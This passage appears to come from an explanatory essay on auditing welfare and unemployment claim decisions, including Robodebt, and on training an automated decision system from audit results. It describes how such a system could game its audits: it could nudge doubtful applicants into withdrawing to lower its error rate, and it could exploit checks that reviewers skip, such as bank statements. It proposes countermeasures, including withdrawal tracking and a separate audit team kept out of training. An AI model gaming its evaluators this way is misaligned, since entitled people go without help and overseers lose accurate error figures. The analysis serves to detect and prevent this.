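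A mistake in the rules is harder to catch, because every reviewer who applies them will repeat it. If Australian auditors had accepted income averaging as lawful, they would have marked most Robodebt demands as correct. In the unemployment audits, investigators examine only the ground on which the state refused the claim, and they know what the state decided because they start from the existing file. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information* acknowledges that a state with simple rules can have a lower error rate than one with strict or complicated rules. The state with the lower rate may not treat people any better. Complaints are valuable because a claimant can object to the rule itself.

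Both programs leave applicants who withdrew before a decision out of their audit samples, and neither can sample people who gave up before applying. A system penalized for wrongful denials could learn to talk doubtful applicants into withdrawing. Its audited error rate would fall while people entitled to help went without it. An office that trains on audits should track the number of withdrawals and follow up on a sample of them.

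The link between ratings and errors can also change once a system learns from ratings. Under System A, 93% of grants are correct, so a formula built from its audits would treat a granted claim as probably valid. If training turned System A into System B, the formula would still predict that about 93% of grants were correct, even though the true figure had fallen to 60%. Checking the formula against the old audits would not reveal this 33-point gap, because its predictions matched them well, but 500 new audits would reveal the gap and correct it.

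The same thing can happen with the audits. If reviewers seldom open bank statements, a system trained on their decisions may learn that errors in bank statements carry no penalty. The office can test for this by having a separate team, with more time per case, audit a fresh random sample after each round of training, and by never using that team's results to train the system.
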